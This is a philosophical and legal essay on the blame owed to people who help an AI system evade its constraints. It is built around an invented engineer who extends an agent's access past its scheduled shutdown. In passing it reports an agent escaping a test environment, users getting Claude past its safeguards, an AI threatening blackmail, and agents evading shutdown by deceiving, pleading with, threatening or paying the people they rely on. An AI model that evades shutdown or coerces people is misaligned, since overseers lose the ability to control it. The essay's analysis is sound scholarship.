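# The moral responsibility of people who knowingly help an AI system evade its constraints

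## The question, the basic concepts and an example to judge

People sometimes help an artificial intelligence (AI) system get past limits that others have set on it. A few do it because they think the system is a conscious being in captivity. Others want money, fear what will happen if they refuse, or don't know they are helping. How much blame they deserve is a question for moral philosophy and, if the help leads to a crime, for criminal law. Philosophers and lawyers have long studied people who help others do wrong. The newer difficulty is that a machine does the damage, and it may not be open to blame even though it can deceive, plead with, threaten or pay the person whose help it needs.

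A constraint is a limit that a developer, an operator (the business running the system) or the law sets on an AI system. A system evades a constraint when it gets past it without permission from those entitled to lift it, so it is not evasion when a company raises its own system's spending limit. A helper is a person whose act or omission assists the evasion. A system can also evade a constraint without a helper. In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026), Stokel-Walker reported that an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

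### Constraints and helpers

Constraints differ in whom they protect. A safety rule, such as a refusal to give instructions for making a weapon, protects outsiders. An access limit fixes which files, accounts or networks the system can reach, and protects the owners of the rest. A scheduled shutdown leaves the decision to stop the system with humans. Commercial restrictions, such as a cap on free use, mostly protect the developer's income. Someone who helps an AI system past a usage cap may have wronged only the company selling it, so the fact that a person helped with an evasion is not enough to judge how much they are to blame.

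The helper is often the user. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, the legal scholar Krook (2026) recounts how Chinese hackers got Anthropic's model Claude past its safeguards and used it to attack thirty targets around the world, succeeding in a small number of cases. Those users both helped the evasion and committed the crime that followed. An employee of the developer or operator is in a different position, because she already holds the credentials and her job gives her duties about how to use them.

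Hired workers are a newer group. On the platform RentAHuman, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision) offer people money for errands in the physical world. Krook quotes a February 2026 listing for someone to meet a man called David at the door of a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi. RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but that figure measures how many people are available, not how many jobs have been done. In *Hire a human*, Pérez Colomé (2026) described the platform's success as symbolic for now. Such workers are hard to judge because each may see one harmless errand and nothing of the plan it belongs to.

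Finally, some people help an AI because they sympathise with it. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a man, identified by his middle name, James, became convinced that ChatGPT was alive. He spent $900 on a computer setup to free it from OpenAI and tried to keep the project secret from the company. He has since told CNN that he was in an AI-induced delusion.

### One engineer, five versions

Real cases differ in too many ways to compare cleanly, but in an invented case we can keep most of the facts the same. In this example, an engineer works for a company that runs an AI agent and has scheduled its shutdown. The agent asks her to extend its access so that it keeps running past that time. She has the technical means to do this but not the authority, and she does it. Two days later the agent damages the records of an outside firm, which loses $1 million.

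What she does at the keyboard is the same in every version. What she believes, and why she acts, varies:

- The deceived engineer has seen an approval for the extension. It is a forgery, and she takes it for real.
- The suspicious engineer suspects that nobody has approved the extension. She does not check.
- The persuaded engineer knows that there is no approval. She acts because she believes that the agent is suffering.
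- The threatened engineer also knows. She acts because she fears exposure of a secret.
- The paid engineer knows, and wants the money.

None of the five wants the outside firm to come to harm. The threat is somewhat realistic, since Krook cites an experiment in which an AI system threatened to leak news of a user's affair.

### Control

Moral responsibility requires more than causing an outcome. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a handbook on AI, gives the example of a scientist who drops a tube of toxin and kills her colleagues. She is only causally responsible if a fly in her eye made her stumble, but she can properly be blamed if she dropped the tube because she wanted them dead. All five engineers are responsible in the causal sense, because the agent would have stopped on schedule without the extension.

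A person who caused an outcome is usually open to blame if she also had control over what she did and knew what she was doing. Philosophers generally treat each condition as necessary and the two together as sufficient, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). Both conditions appear in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, Book III, where an act is voluntary when its source lies in the agent and the agent is aware of the particular circumstances.

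Aristotle defined compulsion narrowly. A man acts under compulsion when the wind or his captors carry him off and he contributes nothing. A sailor who throws cargo overboard in a storm chooses to do it at that moment, though nobody would choose it in the abstract. Much the same is true of a man who does something base because a tyrant holds his parents and children. Aristotle called such acts mixed, and thought them closer to the voluntary. By this standard all five engineers had control. Nobody moved the threatened engineer's hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the ability to do otherwise as one standard account of control, and she had that ability, because she could have refused and faced the consequences. The paid engineer can't plead that the money compelled her. Aristotle argued that if attractive things compelled people, every act would be compelled,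 since people do everything for the sake of something attractive.

The two days that followed raise a harder doubt about the engineer's responsibility, because the engineer was not steering the agent when it reached the firm's records. The philosophers Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow have argued that people cannot fairly be held responsible for what a machine does once it is beyond their control. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* counters with the example of a driver with epilepsy who knows he may have a seizure, drives anyway and injures a cyclist during one. The chapter holds him responsible even though he had no control at the moment of the collision, because he freely took a known risk.

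That seems right about the driver, but it applies to the engineer only to the extent that she knew what might happen. A person with epilepsy can picture the accident in advance, but it is much harder to picture what an AI agent might do with two extra days. The chapter accepts that there may be nobody to blame when the consequences were unforeseeable. The engineer's responsibility therefore depends mostly on the second condition.

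### Knowledge

Aristotle listed the particulars that a person can be ignorant of: who is acting, what he is doing, what or whom he is acting on, with what instrument, to what end, and how. One of his examples is someone who gives a man a drink to save him and kills him instead. Ignorance of these particulars earns pardon, unlike ignorance of right and wrong. The deceived engineer fits this pattern well, since she knows which access she is extending but not that the extension is unauthorised. The persuaded engineer fits less well because she knows that approval is missing, though if the AI agent in fact feels nothing, she is mistaken about two particulars, namely what she is acting on and what good her act will do.

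Aristotle attached two conditions to the pardon. First, the ignorant person must regret the act afterwards. Someone who feels no regret has acted "not voluntarily" but does not count as an involuntary agent. A deceived engineer who felt no regret about the outside firm's loss would fail this condition. Second, the ignorance must not be the person's own fault. Aristotle noted that lawmakers doubled the penalties for drunken offenders, who could have stayed sober, and punished people for what they failed to know through carelessness. The suspicious engineer could fail this second condition.

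Modern philosophers have divided the condition into several kinds of awareness. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it, and she falls and breaks an arm. For John to be blameworthy, he must plausibly be aware of four things: what he is doing, what makes it morally significant, what its consequences may be, and that he could do something else. Philosophers dispute the details. On consequences, some hold that he must have foreseen the kind of injury that occurred, while others require only that he foresaw that someone might get hurt. For the engineers, this dispute could decide who is morally responsible for the $1 million, because a person may well expect trouble from an agent that keeps running past its shutdown without expecting damaged records at another firm.

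Requiring knowledge may be too strict. The philosopher Gideon Rosen imagined a Mr Dorfman who poisons his wife with arsenic bought from a notorious liar. Dorfman has no good grounds for thinking the powder is arsenic, so he does not know that it is. But he correctly believes it is, and he seems no less guilty for lacking good evidence. On that view, a paid engineer who is merely convinced that nobody approved the extension is as blameworthy as one who has seen the refusal in writing.

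### Justification, excuse and liability

The threatened and persuaded engineers meet both conditions at least in part, yet many people would still want to judge them less harshly than the paid one. One could do so by appealing to a justification or an excuse. A justification is a fact that makes an otherwise wrong act permissible. An excuse is a fact that reduces or removes blame for an act that was still wrong. The distinction has its beginnings in Aristotle, who observed that people are sometimes praised for enduring something base for the sake of a great and noble end, while others are only pardoned, for doing what they should not under pressure "which no one could withstand".

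The difference between a justification and an excuse shows in what a colleague who sees the engineer acting should do. The colleague has reason to let her carry on if she is justified, but should stop her and sympathise later if she merely has an excuse. The persuaded engineer would claim a justification, because ending a suffering being is worse than breaking an access rule. That justification holds only if the agent is suffering. *Growing reports of conscious AI from chat interactions*, a post by researchers who study the subject, describes today's systems as probably not conscious, though this isn't certain. If she is wrong about the agent, her honest mistake could at most excuse her. The threatened engineer will normally claim an excuse too, and its strength depends on how bad the exposure would be and what she did to avoid it. Aristotle thought there are some acts that no threat could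 force a person to do.

Blameworthiness, or culpability, is the degree to which a person deserves moral blame. It also differs from liability, which is being open to a legal sanction or a duty to pay. Either can exist without the other. The Congressional Research Service explains in *Mens Rea* that some American "public welfare" offences may require no guilty mind, so a person can commit one without knowing the facts that made her conduct illegal. Krook proposes strict liability of this sort for users and hired workers where the risk is common knowledge.

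In the opposite case, the agent runs for two extra days and harms nobody. The outside firm then has no loss to claim for, but the paid engineer is not obviously a better person. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman, whose view appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, denies that even foreseen consequences add to the blame a person already deserves for deciding to do wrong. If he is right, the $1 million measures what somebody owes but not how guilty the engineer is.

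### The ladder of mental states

Criminal lawyers grade what was in a person's mind. The grading most used in the United States comes from the Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute issued in 1962; England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, reviewed twenty-five states whose culpability provisions show its influence. The ALI Adviser reproduces the text. Applied to the results of an act, its four states of mind look like this:

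| Mental state | What the Code requires | The engineer and the damaged records |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | She extends the access so that the agent will damage the records |
| Knowledge | She is aware that the result is practically certain | She does not want the damage but is practically certain of it |
| Recklessness | She consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act | She sees a serious risk of such damage and goes ahead |
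| Negligence | She should be aware of such a risk, and missing it is a gross deviation from reasonable care | The risk never occurs to her, though it plainly should have |

The plurality opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States* ranks purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence from most to least culpable. According to the American Law Institute's summary (2021), Justice Elena Kagan ranked them this way because a person who acts with purpose or knowledge deliberately chooses the harm, while a reckless or negligent person cares too little about a risk.

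A person can have different levels of culpability for different parts of the same act, because the Code applies the test to each element of an offence separately. The paid engineer knew that the extension had no approval, but she was probably no worse than reckless about the damage, and at most negligent if the danger never crossed her mind. The suspicious engineer looks reckless about the approval. The deceived engineer was negligent if missing the forgery was a gross lapse of care; otherwise she was not culpable at any level.

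The ladder leaves out motive. The persuaded, threatened and paid engineers all knew they had no approval, which puts them on the same rung for that element, but hardly anyone would judge them alike.

### The order of questions

Judging any of the five therefore takes several questions, and it helps to ask them in order. Did she help? That is easy to answer for the engineer and harder for a hired worker who delivers one parcel. Was the wrong letting the agent run past its shutdown, or the damage two days later? We have to settle this before asking what she knew, since she may have known about one and not the other. What pressure was she under? This comes after what she knew because a threat matters most for someone who understood what she was doing. Was she justified, or does the pressure only excuse her? If blame remains, how should she share it with the AI system, if a system can bear any,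 and with the people who built it and set its limits? The last question is what should follow, whether a reprimand, the loss of her job, a bill for part of the $1 million or a criminal charge.

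## What counts as helping, and how much help is enough

The engineer who extends the agent's access past its shutdown helps it most directly, by removing a limit. Other helpers supply something the system lacks, such as an account, money, computing power or physical labor. Some conceal what it is doing, by deleting a log entry or telling a colleague that nothing is wrong. Some only encourage it. An operator may also see that the agent has got past its limits and do nothing to stop it.

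Few of these acts look wrong in themselves. Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, points out that criminal law describes quite narrowly what a principal (the person who carries out the wrong) must do, such as burn, batter or rob. But an accomplice can do almost anything, because almost anything can help somebody. Extending an access window, for example, is routine work when somebody has approved it. If it amounts to complicity (taking part in another's wrong), that must be because of how it connects with the wrong, and philosophers of law disagree about what the connection is.

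### Words, silence and late arrivals

Under the common law, the law that English and American judges built up case by case, encouragement counts as help only if it has some effect on the principal's mind, though Kutz argues that the principal need only register it. Shouting "shoot him!" at a man counts even if he has already decided to shoot, but not if he is deaf. An AI agent may have no mind, but a user's approving message can still change what it does, because a language model computes its next step partly from the text it receives. A message that never reaches the agent has no such effect, like the shout at the deaf man.

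A person who merely stands by is not normally an accomplice. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft Report 22* accepts an omission as a basis for complicity only where the person has a legal duty to act. The Model Penal Code also requires that the person's purpose in not acting was to promote or facilitate the offence. Kutz gives the example of a guard who deliberately fails to sound the alarm during a burglary. The night-shift operator is in the guard's position if her job is to watch the agent and she keeps quiet so that it can get away. If she keeps quiet only out of laziness, she has neglected her job but is not an accomplice.

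The moral line is less firm. Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, holds that preventing wrongs is everyone's concern, so no general rule excuses bystanders. He thinks people may often leave other people's wrongs alone, mainly because each person is better placed to prevent her own. That reason is weak for the operator, who may be able to stop the agent with one command while nobody else knows anything is wrong. It is much stronger for a cleaner who happens to see the same screen.

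Help can also come too late. Kutz describes a New Zealand case, *Larkin v. Police* (1987), in which a man at a party overheard others talking about robbing a liquor store and, without telling them, stood watch outside it. The appeal court found that the burglary was over before he arrived, and convicted him only as an accessory after the fact, a category for people who help offenders once the crime is complete. An AI evasion seldom ends when the agent gets out. If the agent is still running on the second morning, a colleague who wipes the log then is helping it stay out, so her help has not come too late.

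### Whether a helper causes the wrong

In *Complicity, Cause and Blame* (1985), the legal scholar Sanford Kadish argued that the law needs a separate doctrine of complicity because a helper does not cause what the principal freely does. Capps's *Rethinking Accomplice Liability* sets out the argument in steps. A principal is morally responsible for his act only if he chose it freely, which means that earlier events did not determine it. If earlier events did not determine it, nothing caused it, including the accomplice's help. A law that judged accomplices only by what they caused would therefore let many of them go unpunished, so the law makes them answer for the principal's crime instead.

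Kadish (1997), in *Reckless Complicity*, described the law as assuming that "human actions cause, they are not caused", but admitted that he did not find this rationally convincing. He compared two people who take a risk with a car. A father lends his keys to a daredevil son who has never learned to drive, and the son kills someone. A motorist drives over a mountain road in winter with bald tyres and bad brakes, skids, and kills someone. Most people blame the father less than the son, but hardly anyone blames the motorist less because the accident also required a rainstorm, a frost and a hitchhiker at the roadside. Both men took risks whose outcome depended on later events, but in the father's case it depended on another person's choices.

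Capps replies that the argument conflates two meanings of "cause". An accomplice's help is not a sufficient cause of the crime, meaning one that fully explains it, but it can still be a contributing cause. Every free act has many contributing causes, including the birth of the person who acts.

Gardner also thinks that helpers are causes. If a man pays a hitman, his payment causes the death in the ordinary way. The hitman is still the killer and the customer is not, because the customer caused the death through somebody else's killing. On this account, principals and accomplices both change what happens in the world, and the only difference is that accomplices do so through what principals do.

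Kutz drops the causal requirement. On his view, Larkin would have been an accomplice if he had arrived in time, even though the burglars would not have known he was there and his watching would have changed nothing. Kutz thinks a person becomes an accomplice through a state of mind directed both at her own act and at what the principal is doing. Causation matters earlier, when lawmakers decide which kinds of act tend to make crimes more likely, but it need not be present in each case. Kutz had studied large organisations, where many people together do serious harm and each does very little of it, in his dissertation, *Complicity* (1996), and he returned to the subject in a 2000 book.

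### Kadish's premise and the machine

Kadish's argument starts from the freedom of the principal, which makes it hard to apply when a machine does the damage. If freedom means that earlier events do not determine a choice, a program is not free. Randomness in its word selection does not make it free, any more than randomness makes a die free. On this definition, no free act stands between the engineer and the damage. In an example from Capps, a man programs a drone to pick a woman's pocket and is asleep when it does so. He is simply a thief, and the engineer is in the same position.

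Many philosophers prefer a looser sense of freedom, roughly acting on one's own reasons without coercion. Some AI system might be free in this sense, but acts that are free in this sense can have causes, so the premise then fails for human principals too. Either way, the engineer can be a cause of what the agent does.

Kadish observes that the law often punishes people for harm they recklessly cause, but generally requires intention before it punishes them for helping with someone else's crime. The paid engineer was probably no worse than reckless about the outside firm's records. If she had let in a human saboteur just as recklessly, she would probably not count as his accomplice in the damage. If she lets an AI agent keep running, and the agent is only a tool or a hazard, recklessness may be enough, so she could, oddly, be worse off in law than if she had helped a person.

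The drone comparison is imperfect because the thief chose the pocket, while the engineer did not choose the records. An agent that picks its own targets is more like the mountain road, where responsibility depends on whether the driver could foresee the kind of thing that happened. Similarly, on Gardner's definitions, a person who contributes to a death has not caused it if her contribution ran through an abnormal action or event. Damage by such an agent has been harder to call abnormal since July 2026, when an agent running on OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. All of this assumes that the agent is not itself a principal, which is a separate question.

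### "It would have got out anyway"

A helper may argue that the system would have evaded its constraints without her, and sometimes she will be right. If one RentAHuman worker turns down an errand, the agent can choose from several hundred thousand other profiles. An engineer may know that the agent has already found another way around its constraints.

Gardner considers an arms dealer who says that if he did not sell the weapons, somebody else would. The dealer's trading adds his own sales and prevents a competitor's. Gardner denies that the dealer may offset one against the other, because he is responsible for his own sales in a way that he is not responsible for the competitor's. He could appeal to the competitor's sales only if he had traded in order to prevent them. The paid engineer fails this test because she acted for money. An engineer would pass it if she let the agent onto a network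 she can monitor in order to keep it off one she cannot, which it was about to reach. She would then have at least the beginnings of a justification.

Gardner says much the same of a helper whose help was not needed, since a wrong committed with her help replaces one committed without it. Kutz replies that such a difference need not be causal. If you give a murderer a red shirt to wear instead of his green one, you replace a murder in green with a murder in red but contribute nothing to the killing. The objection is fair where the help played no part in the wrong, but weaker where the principal used it. A break-in with a borrowed crowbar depended on that crowbar, even if the burglar could have managed a similar break-in without it, and Kutz grants this. So it matters whether the agent actually ran on the engineer's extension. If it did, she is an accomplice on both accounts. If it got out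 by another route and never used the extension, she is still an accomplice for Kutz, but for Gardner she only tried to help.

Kutz was most concerned with the case of the American government lawyers who wrote memos defending the abusive interrogation of detainees after September 2001. He thought much of the abuse would probably have happened even if they had refused, but he still held them complicit. A colleague who assures the engineer that nobody will mind, after the engineer has already decided to go ahead, is in a similar position on a much smaller scale.

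Kadish would not accept the reply either. According to Kutz, he required only that the help could have contributed to the principal's act. But how easily the principal could have found the same help elsewhere does affect how much help is enough. An early draft of the Model Penal Code would have punished knowing help only where it "substantially facilitates" the crime. Kadish thinks such a limit would spare someone who shows an arsonist how to fasten his seat belt. *Reassessing the Theoretical Underpinnings of Accomplice Liability* (Dressler, 1985) offers three possible tests: substantial participation, control over the crime, and causation. *The Contribution of Complicity* likewise holds that a person who makes no significant contribution is not meaningfully involved.

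Courts have often required much less. Capps recounts *State v. Trout* (2005), in which a man drove companions to a house to recover stolen property. He told the people inside that nobody would hurt them. His companions robbed them, and he eventually pulled one of the robbers off a victim. A Washington court upheld his conviction for robbery, relying partly on testimony that his presence had meant "more manpower". A legal threshold would protect people like him, because a court has to convict or acquit. Moral judgement has less need of a threshold, because we can assign less blame to someone who helped less.

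### A 70% chance without her, 95% with her

Suppose now that the agent has another possible way to evade shutdown, so its chance of success is 70% without the engineer's help and 95% with it. She helps, the agent evades shutdown, and the outside firm loses its $1 million.

On a difference-making view, she is responsible for the evasion only if it would not have happened without her. We can't observe that directly, but we can work out how likely it is. Imagine a hundred such cases, in which the agent succeeds 95 times with her help and would succeed 70 times without it. If her help never backfires, all 70 of those successes are among the 95, so she made the difference in 25 of the 95, or about 26%. If her help sometimes backfires, the figure could be as high as 30 in 95, or about 32%. Either way, she probably made no difference, so someone who holds this view strictly has no good ground for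 blaming her for the evasion.

On a probability-raising view, her help is measured by how much she raised the chance of evasion. She raised it by 25 percentage points, from 70% to 95%. The same change can be described as cutting the chance of the shutdown holding from 30% to 5%, which sounds much worse. If every evasion would end in the $1 million loss, her act had an expected cost of $250,000.

An Alabama court reasoned along these lines in 1894, in a case that Kutz discusses. Tally, a judge, knew that his brothers-in-law meant to kill a man, and he sent a telegram to stop a warning from being delivered to him. They killed the man. The court held that depriving him of a single chance of life was enough, whether or not he would have taken it. Kutz accepts the verdict but denies that removing a chance is the same as causing a death. Moore, in *Causing, aiding, and the superfluity of accomplice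 liability*, also distinguishes accomplices who truly cause a harm from those who raise its chances, as well as from those who are necessary to it and those who are culpable only for their state of mind.

On a participation view, the figures hardly matter. The paid engineer knew that the agent had no permission and chose to join in its evasion, which would be just as true if she had raised the chance from 10% to 11%. This view also distinguishes her from the deceived engineer, who added the same 25 points but thought she was carrying out an approved extension, and so did not knowingly take part in any evasion. The paid engineer had no wish to damage anyone's records, so on this view she took part in the evasion but not in the damage. If she is to blame for the damage, it must be for some other reason, such as the risk she took with other people's property.

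If the agent had been 100% rather than 70% likely to get out without her, her help would not have affected whether it got out or made that more likely. She would then bear no responsibility on either numerical view, unless the agent got out sooner or did more harm because of her. Her responsibility on the participation view would be the same as before.

Clearing her seems less reasonable if two engineers each extend the agent's access without knowing about the other. Each can truthfully say that it would have got out anyway, so clearing them both leaves nobody responsible for something two people did. Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that an event has more than one cause that would have been enough alone. *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* defends the view that complicity requires causal involvement, despite such cases. It argues that if blaming people for these harms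 is fair, we should question the argument from overdetermination before giving up causation, which most doctrines of legal liability rely on.

On the most plausible view, which draws on both sides, the engineer is blameworthy because she took part, and the risk she added is a reasonable guide to how blameworthy she is. If she knew for certain that the agent would get out anyway, helping it was disloyal but not very dangerous. If she found this out only afterwards, she had been willing to make the escape possible, and was lucky that her help wasn't needed.

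### Help that fails

Luck matters even more when the help does not work. Suppose the paid engineer enters the extension, but the system rejects it because an administrator has revoked her credentials. On Gardner's account she may have done wrong, but she is not an accomplice, just as someone who tries and fails to kill is not a murderer. The Model Penal Code treats an attempt to aid as aid, and Kutz lists fourteen states that follow it. If a broken wire had stopped Judge Tally's telegram and the brothers had still killed their victim, then according to Kutz those states would convict Tally of murder, while the common law would not hold him liable at all.

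Neither result satisfies Capps. In one of his examples, *State v. Gelb* (1986), Gelb's companions were playing with a railway switch in New Jersey, and he advised them to wait until an approaching train had passed the warning signal. One of them pulled the switch without waiting. The train had already passed the signal, and the crash killed someone. The court held Gelb liable for manslaughter, though his advice had no effect. If he had pulled the switch himself, too late to have any effect, he would have been liable for nothing, since he was only reckless about the death. Capps would judge helpers by what they themselves did, so someone who intends the crime but fails to help would be guilty of an attempt. That fits the engineer with the revoked credentials well.

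Is someone who gives an AI system credentials that fail as blameworthy as a colleague whose credentials work? This is the problem of moral luck, a term Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made familiar in the 1970s. Nagel described a drunk driver whose car swerves onto the pavement. He has been reckless even if the pavement is empty, but if people are standing there, he has killed them. He controlled his drinking and his driving but not where the pedestrians were. We think people deserve blame only for what they control, yet hardly anyone judges the driver the same way in both cases. Nagel did not think either conviction could easily be given up.

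The case for equal blame is strong here. The two engineers had the same information and motive, and they entered the same command. The only difference between them is what an administrator did that morning, and it would be strange if that made one of them a better person. Kutz thinks the law should likewise distinguish as little as possible between people who are alike in every way that matters morally.

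Williams gives the best reason to hesitate before blaming the two engineers equally. He imagined a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which a bystander does not feel, and we would think less of him if he felt nothing of the kind. The engineer whose extension worked has something like agent-regret to live with and an outside firm to answer to, while the engineer whose extension failed has neither. But this difference is in what they have to answer for and put right, and one can accept it while still blaming them equally for what they chose to do.

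Some help could never have worked. For example, the engineer might extend the access of an agent that somebody had deleted an hour earlier. New York law offers a parallel. Capps cites *People v. Dlugash* (1977) for the rule that a person who shoots a dead man, believing him alive and meaning to kill him, is liable for attempted murder. The engineer's plan was likewise sound given what she believed.

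That is harder to say of the man who bought a $900 computer setup to free ChatGPT, since his method had little or no prospect of success. Kutz would require the kind of act that could have contributed. This is a sensible limit for the law, because people who rely on hopeless methods are seldom dangerous. It is less clear why a hopeless method should reduce moral blame if the person meant to get the system past its limits. If we judge this man gently, it is probably because he was deluded rather than because his method was hopeless.

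## Whether a person can be an accomplice to a machine

An accomplice is guilty because of what somebody else did. Lawyers call this derivative liability, since the accomplice's guilt derives from the principal's wrong. If the engineer lets a human saboteur into the computer room so that he can wreck an outside firm's records, a court can convict her of the damage although she never touched a file. If she helps an AI agent instead, there seems to be nothing for her guilt to derive from:

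1. A person is an accomplice only if the principal has committed a wrong.
2. An AI system that is not open to blame commits no wrong.
3. So a person who helps such a system is an accomplice to nothing.

Courts accept the first premise. Kaiserman (2021), in *Against Accomplice Liability*, quotes an American appeals court for the rule that nobody is guilty of aiding and abetting a crime without proof that somebody committed it. This rule can have strange results. In Kaiserman's example, a woman hands a man a gun and tells him it is loaded with blanks, though she knows the bullets are real. He fires at another person, meaning only to frighten them, and kills them. Because he didn't intend to hurt anyone, he has not committed murder, so the woman can't be an accomplice to murder.

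Coco (2026) argues in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* that help counts as aiding and abetting only if a crime results. If a fully autonomous system performed all of the conduct, there was no crime, unless the law treats machines as persons with minds capable of guilt.

The second premise needs revising, because people who cannot be blamed can still commit crimes. Most serious crimes combine a guilty act with a guilty mind, such as an intention to kill. Kaiserman points out that a man who kills intentionally while insane has both. A court cannot convict him, but he has still committed murder, so someone who knowingly helped him can be an accomplice. An AI system, by contrast, lacks a guilty mind on the usual legal view. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, accept that an AI system can perform a criminal act, such as getting into a protected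 computer, but deny that it can have the state of mind that makes the act a crime. So the argument still works, at least for crimes that require a guilty mind.

The reverse case, in which a machine encourages a human offender, is easier. Krook describes how Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot on the Replika app that he meant to assassinate the Queen, and it replied that this was "very wise". Krook thinks that a person who had encouraged Chail in the same way would probably have been guilty as an accessory. Nobody could be charged for the chatbot's encouragement, but the court could still sentence Chail. When the machine is the principal and the human is the helper, the helper may go free simply because she chose to help a machine rather than a person. Hardly anyone would defend that outcome, but there is much less agreement on how to avoid it.

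### The machine as a tool

The oldest solution is to deny that the engineer is an accomplice. An adult who sends a small child to take a wallet from a coat is the thief. The child is an innocent agent, someone who carries out a wrong without the knowledge or capacity that blame requires, and the law treats the child as the adult's tool. Kaiserman notes that, by the same reasoning, the woman who lied about the blanks killed the victim herself.

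Coco thinks the doctrine is hardly needed for AI. The doctrine lets a court treat a person as an instrument, but an AI system already is one, so anyone who uses it to commit a crime commits that crime directly. In one of Coco's scenarios, a cyberwarfare specialist corrupts the data behind an enemy's targeting system so that it will mistake hospitals for military targets. On this view, the specialist is as directly liable for the attacks as someone who fired the weapons by hand.

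Section 2(b) of Title 18 of the United States Code punishes as a principal anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a federal offence if that person or another had performed it directly. The section does not require whoever performs the act to be guilty of anything, and on its face it does not require a second person to be involved.

All this works well when the human had the plan. In the engineer's case, the agent was pursuing a goal and asked her for one thing it needed. If either was using the other as a tool, the agent was using her.

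An account of intention in Capps helps to show how far the tool analysis applies. Someone who switches on a tumble dryer intends the clothes to spin, even if she is not thinking about the drum, because she knows that this is how the machine dries them. Similarly, someone who hires a bank robber intends him to rough up a teller who refuses to cooperate, because she knows that robbing a bank involves such things. But if the robber has to embezzle money to buy his equipment, and his client does not know that this is part of the job, she does not intend the embezzlement. In general, people intend what their instruments do only as far as they know what the job involves.

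None of the five engineers gave the agent a task, and none knew that it was wrecking another firm's records. If the offence requires an intention to cause damage, the tool analysis doesn't apply to any of them. It would apply to a sixth engineer who extended the agent's access so that it would do the damage. Section 2(b) has the same limit, because it requires the engineer to have willfully caused the act.

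More people can be guilty as principals when recklessness is enough for the offence. Coco describes a general who sends an autonomous weapon into a city, knowing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters before, and it destroys a school. The Yugoslavia tribunal held that recklessness was enough for the war crime of attacking civilians, and under that rule the general could be guilty as a principal. The paid, persuaded and threatened engineers would be in a similar position if they saw a serious risk to other people's records and the law punished reckless damage. So would the suspicious engineer, but only if she suspected more than a missing approval.

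"Tool" is the wrong word for an AI agent that picks its own targets. A person who leaves such an agent running is more like an owner who fails to tie up a dog than one who sets the dog on somebody.

### Judging helpers for their own acts

A more radical solution is to give up the first premise. If the law judged every helper by her own act and state of mind, it would not matter whether the principal was guilty, insane or a machine. Capps offers three arguments for this.

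The first argument is about blame. A criminal conviction publicly condemns a person, and people deserve condemnation only for what they themselves do. An accomplice helps the principal, so convicting her of the principal's act blames her for something she did not do. When lawmakers design the law to have that effect, Capps calls it "a kind of public slander".

The second argument is historical. The common law once refused to try an accessory until it had convicted the principal. Many American states have since moved away from this and now judge an accomplice by her own state of mind and defences. Capps imagines a woman who hires a man to beat up her enemy. She knows that the victim has a medical condition and will die from a punch, but the man does not. She should be guilty of murder even though he is guilty of manslaughter at most. But if the law judges her by her own intentions and excuses,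 Capps sees no good reason why her liability should still depend on his act.

Third, derivative liability gives bad results in actual cases. It can be far too harsh, as in *People v. Machuca* (2014). Rosa Ayon traded insults and gang signs from a van with a member of a rival gang, and one of her companions then shot him dead. A California appeal court upheld her murder conviction even though she had not known that her companion was armed. Derivative liability can also be too lenient, as in *State v. Montanez* (2006). A man opened fire during a standoff, and his companion then shot two people dead. The Connecticut Supreme Court held that the jury should have been able to acquit the first man if his companion was justified in firing, even though the first man may have created the danger. He later took a plea deal that cut his sentence from 56 years to 20. *Montanez* resembles the puzzle about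 machines because one person's guilt depended on the innocence of another.

The first argument is the strongest of the three, but it proves less than it may seem to. Someone who accepts that people answer only for their own acts can still describe the engineer's act as "helping to destroy the records", a description that includes what happened afterwards. The real disagreement is over how to describe a helper's own act, and critics of derivative liability disagree with one another about this.

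Moore argues that crimes generally consist in causing something. Stealing is causing property to move, and killing is causing a death. Because many accomplices also cause these things, Moore considers much of the separate law of accomplices superfluous. Kaiserman thinks this goes too far, because a person who sells a killer his gun has only contributed to causing a death, not killed anyone. Kaiserman would therefore create new offences of contributing to a harm, with longer sentences for larger contributions. Capps wants no new offences, and argues that a person has committed theft if a theft happened because of what they did, in the broad sense in which contributing is enough.

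Kaiserman also proposes a way to measure contributions. Take all the events that together caused a harm. For each one, ask how probable the harm was given that event and the background circumstances. An event's contribution is its own probability divided by the sum of the probabilities for all of them:

contribution of event *i* = P(harm | *i*) ÷ [P(harm | 1) + P(harm | 2) + … + P(harm | *n*)]

Suppose two events led to the damaged records: the engineer extended the agent's access, and the outside firm left a server unprotected. If the chance of damage was 30% given the extension and 10% given the unprotected server, her contribution is 30 ÷ (30 + 10), or 75%. Now suppose the agent had several other ways to stay running. The unprotected server would then have been dangerous whatever she did, so the chance of damage given the server rises to, say, 30%, and her contribution falls to 30 ÷ (30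 + 30), or 50%. Nobody could work out these chances precisely for a real agent, and the answer depends on which events are listed. But the formula applies to machines and people alike, and Kaiserman's offences would apply whether or not the harm came about through another person's actions.

The best defence of derivative liability is that some wrongs do not consist in causing anything. Gardner (2008), in *Moore on Complicity and Causality*, argues that we can understand a table's moving without thinking of anyone who moves it, but we cannot understand an entry, a threat or a promise without someone who enters, threatens or promises. A person who helps a burglar has not entered the house, so the law can convict her of burglary only by deriving her liability from the burglar's. Kaiserman gives the extreme example of someone who encourages a man with amnesia to marry, knowing that he has forgotten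 his first wife. The man is innocent, but the person who encouraged him has not committed bigamy.

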